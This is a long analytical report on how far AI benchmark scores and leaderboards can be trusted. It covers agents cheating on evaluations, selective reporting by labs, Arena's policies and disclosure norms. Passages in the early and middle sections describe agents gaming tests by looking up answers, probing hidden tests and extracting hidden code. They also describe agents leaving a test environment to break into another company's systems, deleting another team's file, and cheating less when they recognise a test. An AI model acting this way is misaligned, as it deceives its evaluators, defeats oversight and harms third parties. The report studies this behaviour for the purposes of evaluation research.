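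The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% without signs of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, nearly always through a web search. Every model cheated at least once except one, which passed no tasks.

In these runs nobody had told the models not to look up solutions, so those that did went against the purpose of the test but broke no stated rule. The researchers therefore repeated the runs with two instructions, a standard one that prohibited cheating and a severe one that also listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

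| Instruction | Passes | Passes with cheating | Tasks solved honestly | Tasks with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 204 | 30 | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 11 | 34.4% | 8.5% |

(The row for the standard instruction covers 21 models, because one model's run was invalid.)

Without an instruction, the honest solve rate, which Kouremetis and colleagues treat as the measure of genuine ability, underestimates what models can do. A model that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out. In the first set of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks but cheated on 11. With the standard instruction, it passed 20, all honestly. GPT-5.4 first passed 10 tasks but solved only two honestly, so the researchers say cheating inflated its score fivefold. With the standard instruction, it solved nine honestly, so its ability was much closer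 to 10 tasks than to two.

If the honest solve rates with instructions are the better guide to ability, cheating inflated the average score by about 6 or 7 percentage points instead of 15. The inflation for individual models is uncertain because each model tried each task only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change about four of a model's 23 results.

Under the severe instruction, web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25, but searches of the test system's own files rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, a model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then cheated. Even these cases are not evidence that developers wanted their models to cheat.

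Earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating. NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another team in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their broader definition, which includes failed attempts and searches for a challenge by name. They also suspect that other evaluations already included instructions against cheating. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used and the instructions given.

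The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same behaviour when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

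Cheating can also spread when several agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The same model's score may therefore reflect more cheating when it is tested in a team than when it is tested alone.

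### One set of runs, two scores

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. This decision changed one result by a factor of about 24. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results of many tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

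Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

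The figure can jump this far because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passes most of the long tasks, honestly or not, the curve does not fall to one half until far beyond the longest tasks METR has, so the result is an extrapolation. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the 270-hour figure is not a serious estimate of ability. Like Dreadnode's honest solve rate, the 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating.

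OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Someone who saw only which tasks the model passed could not have told which passes were honest.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The cheating test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows some of the results.

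| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between companies are too large to be due to chance, but they do not show a trend over time. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated in 18.6% of runs. To show that new models generally cheat less, Gray Swan would have to compare each model with its predecessor from the same company.

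The scenarios also resemble ordinary work more than a benchmark. In one, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage, and one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate of such behaviour is good for customers, but it does not measure how many points cheating adds to a score on Cybench or Terminal-Bench.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development, compared with 4.1% for each in Gray Swan's test. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

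The findings come from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests, and the rate in everyday use could be higher. This is less worrying for leaderboards, because a model that cheats less when it recognises a test will also have a less inflated score. But recognising a test did not always prevent cheating in earlier models. Under Dreadnode's severe instruction, every model was told that it was in a monitored evaluation, and eight of the 22 still had at least one pass that involved cheating.

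### When rankings survive inflated scores

All of this is evidence against taking a score literally. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the models' absolute scores are too high.

The best evidence comes from the image benchmark ImageNet. Researchers had reused its test images for years, so there was good reason to suspect that models had adapted to them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new images using the original procedure and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, so the old scores were still a good guide to which model was better.

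The recall formula shows why this can happen. If models A and B remember the same share c of the answers, the difference between their scores is

S_A − S_B = (1 − c)(a_A − a_B)

If two models have memorized the same share of a benchmark's answers, the gap between their scores shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. If the shares differ, the order can change. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks by skill and has memorized no answers, while model B solves 65% by skill and has memorized some answers, spread evenly across the tasks it can and can't solve. B overtakes A if it has memorized more than about 14% of the answers. At 20%, it scores 72%.

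Dreadnode's results support Hardt on the broad order of models. The four models with the most passes when nobody had prohibited cheating were Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With the severe instruction, the same four had the most honest solves, although GLM-5.1 tied with Opus 4.8. Raw pass counts were less useful for comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 10 tasks, but GPT-5.4 solved two honestly and Gemini solved nine. With the standard instruction they solved nine and 12, a difference that could be chance. The two models therefore behaved very differently despite their equal scores, and may have differed slightly in ability.

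In METR's results, the ranking of models depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours under one rule for cheating and 270 hours under another, which would put it either behind Mythos Preview or far ahead. The margins of error are wide, but ranking the two models still requires choosing a rule. Models that differ this much in how often they cheat do not meet the condition that kept the order stable on ImageNet.

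Hardt's own research identifies another exception. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that one family of models can look better than another because it has had more practice on the kind of task in a benchmark, which the researchers do not regard as misconduct. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared once every model was given the same additional practice. The unequal shares of Arena data could have a similar effect on Arena's ranking.

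One proposed remedy is to train all the models on the same relevant material before testing them. This works for models with open weights. For most proprietary models, outsiders would need the provider's help, and the result would apply to a specially trained version rather than the one customers use.

A correct ranking also doesn't show how capable each model is in absolute terms. OpenAI uses evaluations like these to decide whether a model is safe to release, which depends on what the model can do, not on whether it is ahead of a competitor's. If every model's score on a hacking test is 15 points too high, the order may be right, but a lab could still conclude that its model has crossed a danger threshold when it has not. Tests that reject correct solutions could instead cause a lab to miss that its model has crossed the threshold.

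## What labs and operators gain from high scores

A lab can move up a leaderboard by building a better model, or by testing and reporting in ways that raise only the score. Suppose that such a method raises a score by g points, that each point is worth v to the lab, and that the method costs c. If outsiders detect it with probability d and the lab then loses L, the method pays when

vg > c + dL

Labs have an incentive to game leaderboards if high scores are valuable, some ways of raising them cost less than improving the model, and detection is unlikely or lightly punished. For example, if a higher rank is worth $10 million, gaming the leaderboard costs $1 million, and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $90 million to remove the incentive.

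### What a high score is worth

High scores bring publicity. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, and journalists use the rankings to track which labs are ahead. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* directs readers who want to know "who's up and who's down" to Arena.

The effect on sales and investment is much less certain. Singh and colleagues, quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, write that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions, but this is a general remark, not a finding of their study. The boldest claim comes from an interview with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive. In 2025 Google tested an image model on Arena under the codename Nano Banana and later released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. According to the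 notes to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, this changed Google's market share overnight and moved billions of dollars in stock. The notes give no data, and Arena benefits if people believe its tests move markets. Even if Google's shares rose, the cause may have been the model itself, which people could try, rather than its rank.

Good models tend to have high scores and sell well, so a link between scores and sales would not prove that the scores caused the sales. A better test would compare pairs of models with almost the same rating, one listed first and the other second. If the first consistently attracted many more customers, its rank would be the likely reason. Some buyers may pay less attention to rankings than they used to. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding, describes businesses that are no longer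 satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. Researchers may also prefer to join a lab that seems to be winning, but this is a guess.

### Cheaper ways to raise a score

A lab spends nothing by leaving a bad result out of a launch table. Private testing on Arena is also cheap for a lab that has already trained several variants, because volunteers write the questions and cast the votes, and the lab mainly pays to run the models. According to Arena, by late April 2025 users had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in over 300 pre-release tests.

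Arena disputes that this is a shortcut, and wrote in its reply to Singh and colleagues that any non-trivial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". That is reasonable for the part of the gain that isn't luck, if a variant that voters prefer counts as an improvement. But the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick apparently owed most of its lead over the public version to Meta's customisation for conversation, and customising an existing model takes much less work than building one that is better at everything.

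Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, so some testing now costs money. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says customers pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use. The cost is probably still small compared with that of training a new model.

### What happens to labs that get caught

Outsiders noticed the problem with Llama 4 within days. Meta had released the weights, so independent testers could run the evaluations themselves, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* recounts. With a proprietary model, they would have had to rely on the lab's own service. Selective reporting is even harder to detect, and Singh and colleagues could only estimate how many private variants Meta had entered. Nobody can use the known cases to calculate how likely detection is, because they exclude the undetected ones.

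The known penalties from outside Meta were mild. Arena publicly criticised the company, released the battles and clarified its rules. The consequences within Meta were apparently more serious. In January 2026, Yann LeCun said that the Llama 4 results had been fudged. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the entire generative AI organisation. LeCun added that many people had left and more would follow. In June 2025, two months after Llama 4's launch, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth about $14 billion. Wang went on to run a new lab for Meta's most advanced models.

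LeCun's account is evidence that misleading scores can end careers, but he is the only source for Zuckerberg's reaction, and he was leaving Meta after the company had made Wang his boss. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sidelined the organisation after Llama 4 flopped and the team faced accusations of fudging benchmarks. He might have done the same over a weak model with honest scores, and it is unclear how he would have reacted to fudged results for a successful model.

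### Why an incentive does not prove intent

The leading labs have much the same reasons to want a high score, but they behaved differently, so the incentive alone cannot explain what any one lab did. By Singh and colleagues' count, Meta tested far more private variants on Arena in early 2025 than any other company, and several companies tested only one or two.

Testing a large number of variants does not prove that a lab meant to mislead anyone. A team may enter 27 variants to find out which one users like best, release the winner and quote its rating at the launch. Each step is ordinary engineering, yet the rating will be just as inflated as if the team had planned it. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence of what the team knew, such as internal messages or testimony from people who took part.

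### A game between two labs

Labs compete for rank, so the value of selective reporting depends on what rivals do. Suppose labs A and B are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Each lab can either test one variant and publish its rating, or test 27 equally good variants and publish the highest rating, which adds about 20 points on average. The table shows lab A's expected lead over lab B.

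| | B publishes its only test | B publishes the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its only test | 0 | −20 |
| A publishes the best of 27 | +20 | 0 |

A gains 20 points by testing 27 variants instead of one, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If 20 points are worth more to each lab than the cost of 26 extra tests, both will run them. They then tie, as they would have with one test each, but both have paid for 26 more. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

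The labs could avoid this if each agreed to test only once and could see whether the other kept its word. Private testing makes compliance hard to check, because neither lab knows how many anonymous variants the other has entered.

To see what happens to readers, suppose instead that A's model is truly 15 points better than B's:

| What the labs publish | A's expected lead | Chance that A ranks first |
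|---|---|---|
| One test each | 15 | 86% |
| A's only test, B's best of 27 | −5 | 33% |
| The best of 27 from each | 15 | 98% |

When only one lab selects (middle row), the worse model usually comes first. When both labs select (last row), the correct order is more likely than with a single test each, because the best score among 27 equally good variants varies less by chance than the score of one variant (by about 5 points instead of 10).

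Readers still have less information than the labs. If each lab published all 27 ratings, readers could average them and get an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points and no upward bias. Instead, they see ratings that are about 20 points too high, which makes both labs look better than a third lab that tested once.

Readers also do not know which row of the table applies. If they know only that each lab ran between one and 27 tests, the expected difference from selection alone could be anywhere from −20 to +20 points, so they cannot be sure that a 15-point lead reflects a better model.

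### Why silence does not give labs away

Economists have found conditions under which nobody could gain by hiding results. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know how good their product is and can withhold information, but whose buyers can check whatever they do reveal. Both concluded that these sellers end up revealing everything, a result known as unravelling.

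Suppose labs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each lab decides whether to publish its score. If readers assume a silent lab scored 50, the average, every lab above 50 will publish to avoid looking worse than it is. The remaining silent labs all scored below 50, so readers lower their estimate to 25. Labs between 25 and 50 then publish too, and the estimate falls to 12.5. This continues until every lab with a score above 0 has published, because readers treat silence as a sign of a low score.

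This works only if publishing costs little and readers know that every lab has a score. Readers must also notice when a score is missing and assume the worst. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when investors do not know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can then stay silent, because investors cannot tell that manager from one who has no news.

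The same example shows how much can stay hidden. Let p be the probability that a lab ran the benchmark, and let t be the score that readers assume when a lab is silent. A lab that has a score publishes it only if it is above t. The silent labs are then a mixture of those that never ran the test, whose models would average 50, and those that scored below t, which average t/2. Readers' estimate is correct on average if

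t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

If half of all labs ran the test, the threshold t for publishing a score is about 41. A lab that scored 5 can stay silent, and readers will treat it as though it had scored 41. The threshold falls to about 24 if 90% of labs ran the test, and to 0 if all of them did. Unravelling is then complete, meaning that every lab publishes its score.

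A missing score should therefore be the strongest evidence of a poor result when nearly every lab runs the benchmark. When launch announcements routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores, readers had good reason to wonder why a new programming model came without one. A missing score on a little-known benchmark doesn't raise the same suspicion, because the lab may never have run it.

Readers see a lab's score but not how many variants it tested to get it. A lab that tested 27 could prove it by publishing all the results, but a lab that tested only one cannot prove there were no others without the operator's help. Its claim looks the same as a false claim from a lab that tested 27, so honest labs cannot pressure the rest to disclose by coming forward first.

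Emeric Henry studied a similar problem in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty* (2009), where a party with a stake in the outcome privately decides how much research to do and which results to reveal. When others cannot see how much research the party did, they suspect that some results are missing. The party may then do more research than it otherwise would, just to meet their expectations.

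Leaderboards could have the same effect. If readers assumed that every rating was the best of 27, they would subtract 20 points from each. A lab that had tested only one variant would then have its model underrated by 20 points, and could correct this only by testing 26 more. Greater scepticism would stop readers from being fooled on average, but it would also push labs that had tested less to test as much as the others. Small labs would suffer most because they can least afford to train and run so many variants.

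### How Arena makes money

Operators could make selective reporting harder, but some earn money from the labs they rank. Arena became a company in April 2025. That September the company, then called LMArena, launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that offered model labs, other businesses and developers detailed analyses of how people respond to a model, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

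| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No paid service yet | Roughly $600 million |
| January 2026 | Over $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | No new funding round |
| October 2026 | No new figure | $3.1 billion |

The January valuation comes from the company's own press release, where LMArena (2026) called it nearly triple the value after the previous round in May 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) gives the revenue at that time. The June figure comes from Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months*. IT之家 reports the October valuation, which came with $200 million in new investment.

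Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year, so $100 million means Arena was earning about $8.3 million a month. Constantin points out that this income is not recurring like subscription income, because customers pay for what they use. Revenue could fall quickly if labs did less testing, though some of it comes from other businesses.

Design Arena, a newer platform where users compare models' designs, is in the same position as Arena. Sacra estimates that it had annualised revenue of $60 million in July 2026. Most of that came from a few large customers, especially leading AI labs, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and tests timed for launch day. An operator that depends on so few customers would lose a lot of revenue if one left.

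### The possible conflict of interest

The most obvious worry is that an operator might change the ranking to please a customer. Arena responds that the public leaderboard is free and separate from the paid service. LMArena promised to evaluate all public models in the same way "regardless of any commercial interest". According to the notes to the Latent Space interview, the leaderboard is "a charity, not a pay-to-play system", and no company can pay to add or remove a model.

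Arena also argues that favouritism would be bad for business. When LMArena announced that it was becoming a company, it wrote that neutrality and the community's trust would always be "essential to the success of our business". This is a strong argument against outright manipulation. Labs buy the evaluations because people believe the votes are real, and a proven case of vote-rigging could destroy that belief and most of the company's value.

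The argument is weaker against conflicts of interest that involve no false votes. Arena earns more when labs test more, so a strict limit on the number of private variants could reduce its income. It also sells information about what voters like. A lab can use this information to tune its next model to the leaderboard, and could gain an advantage there even if Arena counted every vote correctly. According to Constantin, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, whose human workers help labs refine their models.

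Some of LMArena's rules benefit labs but have other justifications. For example, LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so that users can try any model it ranks. The rule also means that a lab's weaker, unreleased variants never appear.

The timing suggests that money from labs did not originally cause these problems. Labs were already testing many variants privately in early 2025, before Arena had a paid service. Sales to labs may still make the policy of allowing private testing harder to change. These sources contain no evidence that Arena has altered a ranking for a customer.

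The question matters more as Arena takes on a larger role. In its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to do this. It has added an alignment ranking based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. A lab could use a high rank to reassure regulators as well as customers.

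### Dependence on early access

An evaluator can depend on labs even if it takes no money from them. Unreleased models attract visitors to Arena because people enjoy trying new systems and guessing what is behind the codenames. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there as "summit" before its release. If a large lab stopped sending models before release, Arena could lose visitors and their votes.

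Testers such as Artificial Analysis need early access to publish results on launch day, when interest is greatest. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning. An evaluator that depends on a lab in this way may hesitate to publish harsh criticism in case the lab withholds its next model. This is a possible pressure, not a documented case of retaliation. Refusing early access doesn't always solve the problem, because some cheating is visible only in records that the lab controls.

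### What limits exaggeration

Customers notice if a highly ranked model does poor work, and many can switch to a competitor. This limits large exaggerations much more than small ones. A model that is truly 20 points better than another wins about 53% of votes against it under the rating formula, and few users would notice if that advantage were missing. The gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick was about seven times as large, and people did notice.

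Rivals and independent testers also have reasons to check one another's results. They can expose a score that nobody else can reproduce if they have access to the same system and know the test settings. But repeating a test does not reveal how many variants the lab tried first, and if luck inflated the score only slightly, a lower second result could look like ordinary noise.

Labs also need accurate tests for their own decisions. A lab that believed its own inflated scores might release a weak model or spend its computing power on the wrong training method. This risk gives it a good reason to keep honest internal records, but no reason to publish them. It can compare all 27 variants carefully in private and still announce only the best rating.

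## What labs and operators are expected to disclose

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about which facts a company should publish with a result. From weakest to strongest, it can be a custom, a leaderboard operator's rule, or a legal duty. Labs follow customs because readers and rivals expect them to, and they risk only criticism if they don't. An operator's rule binds any provider that wants a place on the leaderboard, and the operator can remove the entry of a provider that breaks it. A legal duty applies whether or not a company cares about leaderboards, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

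Whether outsiders can check the facts a provider discloses does not depend on how strict the disclosure norm is. A provider can safely break even a strict norm if nobody outside the company can tell.

### Arena's rules

Arena has revised its rules several times since the Llama 4 episode. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, a model can appear on the public leaderboard if people can download its weights, buy access through an API with public prices, or use it in a widely available service such as ChatGPT.

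A provider can also get a rating shortly before release. It must offer the model in Direct Chat, where Arena's users choose which model to talk to, and publicly promise a general release within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that this model is identical to the one it will release. If the release is late or the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

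All the provisions in the table are operator's rules.

| Arena's rule | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The public must be able to use the model | Yes, by trying it |
| For an early rating, the provider confirms that the tested and released models are identical | Only by saving answers before the release and comparing them with later ones |
| The provider keeps the model available for at least 30 days | Yes, but not whether the model stays unchanged |
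| A score from private testing is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive | The label is visible, but the policy does not say how many votes are enough |
| Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score | Yes, because Arena announces the public models it adds |
| A provider may test several private variants and withdraw any of them | No, because Arena does not publish a list of them |

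The confirmation that the models are identical rests on the provider's word until someone finds a difference. The policy does not require Arena or the provider to publish the confirmation, and does not assign anyone to look for differences. Outsiders could run a model equality test on a model in Direct Chat, but they would have to start collecting answers before the release, when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

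Models tested under an anonymous label have even less protection. If the provider later releases such a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary. The policy does not mention a written confirmation and assumes that the anonymous and released models are the same.

The penalty is also mild. A provider whose released model differs from the tested one loses its place on the leaderboard only until Arena has tested the public version, and by then the launch publicity is over.

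Arena has since published another version of the policy, which is undated but mentions the agent mode launched in June 2026. It limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" available to the global public, which should exclude services that forward questions to other companies' models. It also omits the sentence that let providers choose a system prompt, so it is unclear whether they still can. The rules on private variants are essentially the same.

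Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a privately tested model was labeled "provisional" only if its lab had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and the label came off after a fixed number of new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release. A lab can therefore no longer avoid the label by testing only 10 variants, but readers don't know when Arena will remove it.

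New votes correct a score fastest if Arena discards the old ones. According to its changelog, Arena did this on 12 July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, and the policy does not commit Arena to doing the same for other models.

Arena has weakened its promises about data. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that others could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", though it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. An outsider with a sample of the votes can test how Arena calculates ratings but cannot confirm a particular model's rating.

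### What became of the five recommendations

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ended with five changes that Singh and colleagues considered urgent. Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Refused for private variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants per provider | Refused |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
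| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted |
| Publish a complete list of removed models | Adopted |

Arena replied to the first recommendation that it had always published results only for publicly available models, and that private testing helps providers find their best model. People choosing a model have little use for ratings of models they can't get, but readers who want to know how much selection went into a published rating need at least the number of variants tested, and preferably their scores. Arena could publish these without identifying the variants. Its May 2025 policy already allowed it to release votes on unlisted models under the label "anonymous".

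Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each provider to three variants at a time. If three variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will be overrated by about 8.5 points on average, compared with 20 points for the highest-rated of 27. However, a lab could test three variants, withdraw them and test three more, reaching 27 after nine rounds. The limit would therefore be much less effective without the first recommendation, and the researchers wanted the two together.

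Arena refused to set a numerical limit on private variants, replying that larger labs enter more because they develop more models. Letting every provider enter as many as it likes is formally equal treatment, but a lab that has the resources for only two variants gains little from permission to enter 30. The current policy still limits private testing only by "our system's constraints". It requires at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so up to 80% of battles could include an unreleased model.

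The third recommendation was meant to stop proprietary models from collecting a growing share of the data. The researchers proposed, as one possible rule, removing the lowest-rated 30% of each group. Arena instead removes models for reasons such as age, price and rating. In May 2025 it could retire a model with 3,000 votes if, for instance, more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. In its 2026 policy, Arena replaces these thresholds with examples and reserves a general right to remove models. Rules that ignore the type of licence can still affect open models more if those models tend to have lower ratings.

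In its reply, Arena did not directly address equal removals, but it disputed how badly open models were doing. It put their share at 40.9% and objected that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The final paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and open-weight models at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the total and differ mainly in which models they call open.

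Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to return to its earlier sampling method, which favours pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain. Under the May 2025 policy, Arena partly did this by showing a new model five times as often as an ordinary one until it had 3,000 votes. But it also showed the ten highest-rated models three times as often, to make the site more enjoyable. The 2026 policy keeps the extra exposure for new and leading models but gives no numbers, and the later version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

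Arena's reweighting of votes answers the statistical objection to uneven sampling, but not the objection that it gives some providers more data.

Arena now keeps a public list of models retired from battles, in line with the fifth recommendation. In April 2026 it also released the full history of its leaderboards, so outsiders can check whether the list includes the models that disappeared from the ranking. They cannot check for private variants this way, because those were never in the ranking.

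### What labs say in launch posts

When a lab publishes its own scores, no operator sets the rules, and what the announcement includes depends on custom. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) examines several announcements from that year and argues that every score should come with an audit trail.

Some labs have begun to warn readers that a model may have memorized benchmark answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic added a footnote to its launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7, saying that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three versions of SWE-bench.

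These notes help, but a reader can't correct a score without knowing how many tasks were flagged. That number is enough to put limits on the score for the remaining tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% and the lab has flagged 10% of the tasks. If the model passed all the flagged tasks, it passed 50 of every 90 remaining tasks, or 56%. If it passed none of them, it passed 60 of every 90, or 67%. If the lab also published a result for each task, readers could calculate the score exactly. An outsider still could not confirm that the lab had flagged the right tasks, since that may require access to the training data.

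The same gap affects corrections to the benchmarks. OpenAI reported how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were faulty, but according to Ganhotra it did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, others cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

Labs also report results on internal benchmarks, which nobody outside the company can run. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement did not include results for other companies' models or describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. Anthropic likewise compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, led the announcement of its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

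Without knowing the number of tasks, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's 4.6-point improvement is larger than chance would produce. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points with 100 tasks, so the improvement could easily be noise. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the improvement would probably be real.

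Labs have a good reason to keep a benchmark private, because models can't train on questions that never leave the company. But an outside organisation could hold the questions instead and test several companies' models on them, which would protect the questions and allow the models to be compared.

Some announcements of public benchmark results state the harness and the effort setting, though the September 2026 launches disclosed them only partly. Operators can make disclosure more consistent by putting the settings in the entry's name. In July 2026, for example, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding leaderboard at the "xhigh" effort setting with the label "codex-harness", and three weeks later added it at the same effort without that label. It also renamed Kimi K3 on another leaderboard to show that the model was running at maximum effort. These labels show which configuration earned the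 score, but not how many configurations the provider tried first.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. Adoption is voluntary, and the intended readers include developers, companies that use AI and independent evaluators, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Public comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's list of the centre's news still did not include a final version in early December.

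NIST's draft AI 800-2 advises giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks, and treats the release of transcripts (full records of what a model did in each run) as an emerging practice.

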